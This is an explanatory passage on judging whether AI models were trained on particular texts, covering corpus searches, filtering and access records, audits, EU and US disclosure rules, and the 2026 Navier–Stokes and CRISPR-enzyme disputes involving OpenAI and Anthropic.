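Developers' published cutoff dates are less reliable. Zhang and colleagues note that a developer may update a model without changing the official date, and that OpenAI has acknowledged using some data from after the cutoff in both pre-training and post-training. For a model that runs only on the company's servers, a tester needs to know the date of the last training step of any kind and that the company is still serving that version. The tester also has to turn off web search.

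A late publication date doesn't show that the content is new. Twelve of the 5,000 Wikipedia controls from 2024 repeated older text, and a new exam problem may be an old one with different numbers. An author may also have shared drafts, or put them into a chatbot, long before publishing, so the relevant date is when the author first shared the text in any form.

For most books and benchmarks, the publication date can't establish whether a model was trained on them, because a text from before the cutoff may or may not be in the training data.

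### Searching the complete corpus

When a developer publishes the whole training corpus, anyone can search it for the text. A match proves that the text is in the corpus, but a search that finds nothing rules out only the kinds of match it could have detected in the data it covered.

Exact and *n*-gram searches miss paraphrases and translations, as the GPQA questions in Soofi S showed. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) searched the training corpus of Olmo 3 by meaning, using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that similar meanings get similar numbers. It found that contamination by duplicates in meaning remains widespread despite *n*-gram filters. A search by meaning needs a similarity threshold, so it also produces misses and false alarms, and people still have to judge whether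 two similar problems are the same.

The corpus also has to be complete. OLMo 2's developers added the GSM8K training questions during post-training, so searching only the web text from the earlier stage could have missed them. If a company builds on another company's model, its own data covers only what it added, and the other company may not have published the rest.

Text generated by other models is harder to check for contamination. Developers often train on solutions written by a stronger model. If the stronger model has memorised a benchmark, its solutions may pass on the benchmark's methods and answers in new wording. A developer who trained on those solutions could publish every training file and truthfully say that the benchmark was not among them. To rule out this kind of contamination, someone would also have to search the stronger model's training data, which is often secret.

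### Filtering records, access logs and outside checks

Companies that keep their corpora secret can still share their filtering records, which list the rules applied, the files covered and the text removed. Such a record is good evidence that copies matching the rules are gone. But if a filter removed 40 copies of a book, the book was common in the source material, so altered copies and long quotations may well have survived.

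Access logs record who or what opened a file. If a complete log shows that no training job read a folder, the text in that folder didn't enter the training data directly. But the log may not cover earlier copies of the text, or a dataset that another team derived from the folder.

An outside check is more convincing if the developer commits to the records before any dispute. One way to do this would be as follows:

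1. During training, the developer calculates a cryptographic hash of every data file and log, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes. It deposits the hashes with an outside body.
2. When a dispute arises, an auditor receives the files under a confidentiality agreement, checks them against the hashes and searches them.
3. The auditor picks random stretches of the training run, repeats them from saved copies of the model, and checks that the logged data leads from one copy to the next.

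The last step matters because a genuine file may not be the only one the developer used. The timing matters because a developer can construct a misleading record afterwards. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) shows this for small image classifiers by constructing, for any training example, a plausible training record that omits the example but still leads to the same model. A record made after a lawsuit begins could therefore seem to prove the absence of data that the developer had used.

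### What the law requires developers to disclose

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. Under the European Commission's template, the summary lists large public datasets and the web domains that supplied the most text, generally the top 10%. It also states whether the developer trained on users' interactions or on the output of other models. California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires a high-level summary that includes the sources or owners of the datasets, whether they contain copyrighted material, and when the developer collected them.

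Neither law requires a list of individual works. A summary that names a newspaper's website is useful evidence that some of the newspaper's articles were in the data. Leaving the site out is little evidence that the articles were absent, because the site may fall outside the top 10% or other sites may have copied them.

Some bills would shift the burden of proof to developers. The TRAIN Act, which Senator Peter Welch reintroduced in the US Congress in 2025, would let copyright owners subpoena a developer's training records. If the developer didn't comply, courts would presume that it had copied the work unless it proved otherwise. A bill introduced in the French Senate in December 2025 would go further, presuming that the developer used a work whenever some indication, such as the model's output, makes that plausible, unless the developer disproves it.

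Under such a rule, a recited passage would easily trigger the presumption. The developer would need dated records to rebut it, since a model's failure to recite the text would do little. This would give companies a reason to keep such records, but a small developer with poor records could lose a case about a text it never used.

### Buckmaster and OpenAI

In September 2026, a dispute arose over a text that few people had seen. OpenAI published a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can produce infinite speeds in a finite time under a smooth outside force. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had been working on closely related problems with Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic. Buckmaster describes the collaboration as purely personal. In mid-August, they found the same kind of breakdown for the Euler equations, which ignore viscosity.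 Scientific American reports that Buckmaster announced this result the night before OpenAI announced its own.

Buckmaster and Alpöge put their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, throughout the project. Buckmaster says he asked OpenAI whether its model had trained on those sessions or had access to them. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career* quotes an account in which he asked again about training and "did not get an answer". He was also suspicious because OpenAI's proof used an outside force, an approach he believed almost nobody else was pursuing. But he says he doesn't know whether OpenAI used the drafts, and he isn't accusing anyone.

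According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), its researchers heard a rumour on September 1 that two Millennium Prize problems had been solved, and they set a new internal model to work on all the open ones. Separate groups of agents received every official version of the Navier–Stokes problem, with and without a force. OpenAI says neither its researchers nor the agents saw any of Buckmaster and Alpöge's work before it was released, and acknowledges that they obtained the Euler result with a force first. It adds that the proofs differ significantly.

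OpenAI's post says it is unlikely that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but that the company "cannot rule out" the possibility. Smithsonian Magazine's *AI may have solved a longstanding math problem* quotes a firmer statement, that Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the last two months could not have influenced the system in any way, including training. The two statements are compatible because those two months cover the August breakthrough but not the earlier part of the project, which had lasted most of a year.

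If an outsider got access to the internal model, gave it the first half of one of Buckmaster's drafts, and it didn't produce the second half, that would be almost no evidence about whether OpenAI had trained on the draft. Each draft would probably have appeared in the data only a few times, and the Hubble models showed almost no trace of texts that appeared so rarely. Removing identifying details or summarising the sessions would also have changed the wording. Most importantly, the dispute is about a mathematical idea, and a model could learn from the drafts that a smooth force is a promising approach without memorising any of their sentences.

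A positive result on the idea would also be hard to interpret, because OpenAI's model could have learned the approach from papers by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Both Buckmaster and Scientific American say the two originally developed it.

Several kinds of records would be stronger evidence than any prompt. The account's settings and contract would show whether OpenAI was entitled to train on the sessions, which Live Science describes as unclear. Data-processing records could show whether the sessions entered a de-identified dataset and, if so, whether they were then used in a training run or dropped. Those records would have to cover the earlier models as well as the new one, which OpenAI began training on August 28 and replaced with a further-trained version during the search. Access logs would show whether any employee or agent opened the sessions.

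The agents' messages would be the best evidence of where the approach came from. The agents sent 2.7 million messages while trying to solve Navier–Stokes, and an auditor could look for where the decisive idea first appeared and check what the agents had read just before. The agents could search a stored copy of the web, so the auditor would also need that copy. OpenAI says it offered to show Buckmaster and Alpöge all its prompts. These would show how much guidance people gave the agents, but not what the model had learned beforehand.

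OpenAI could also repeat the search with a model whose training data it had collected before the Codex sessions began. If that model found a similar proof, the sessions were evidently not necessary, although OpenAI might still have used them. If it failed, that might only be because it was a weaker model.

None of these records could rule out that a rumour helped OpenAI. OpenAI acknowledges that it started its search because of one, which it later realised was about Buckmaster and Alpöge. Hearing that someone has solved a problem is a good reason to spend more effort on it, so the rumour could have helped even if no draft ever entered OpenAI's training data.

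### The Copenhagen team and Anthropic

A similar dispute began the same month in biology. Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists use to edit genes. According to CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (October 2026), Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, objected that the discovery was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude.

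Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic told the New York Times in September that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team can't access them.

Searching for the Copenhagen team's wording would be even less useful here than in the mathematics dispute. Two groups that find the same enzymes in the same databases will report the same sequences, so matching sequences wouldn't show copying. Claude would be expected to fail to recite the team's notes if Anthropic's account were true, but it would probably also fail if Anthropic had trained it on one copy of them.

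Checking the two explanations also requires different records. An auditor could check Anthropic's statement about transcripts, which concerns its data pipeline and permissions, against training manifests and access logs. Even if those records showed no contamination, they would not rule out Mestre's preferred explanation, which is about human guidance. Checking that would require the dated instructions that Anthropic's staff gave the agents, and any changes they made during the 21 hours.
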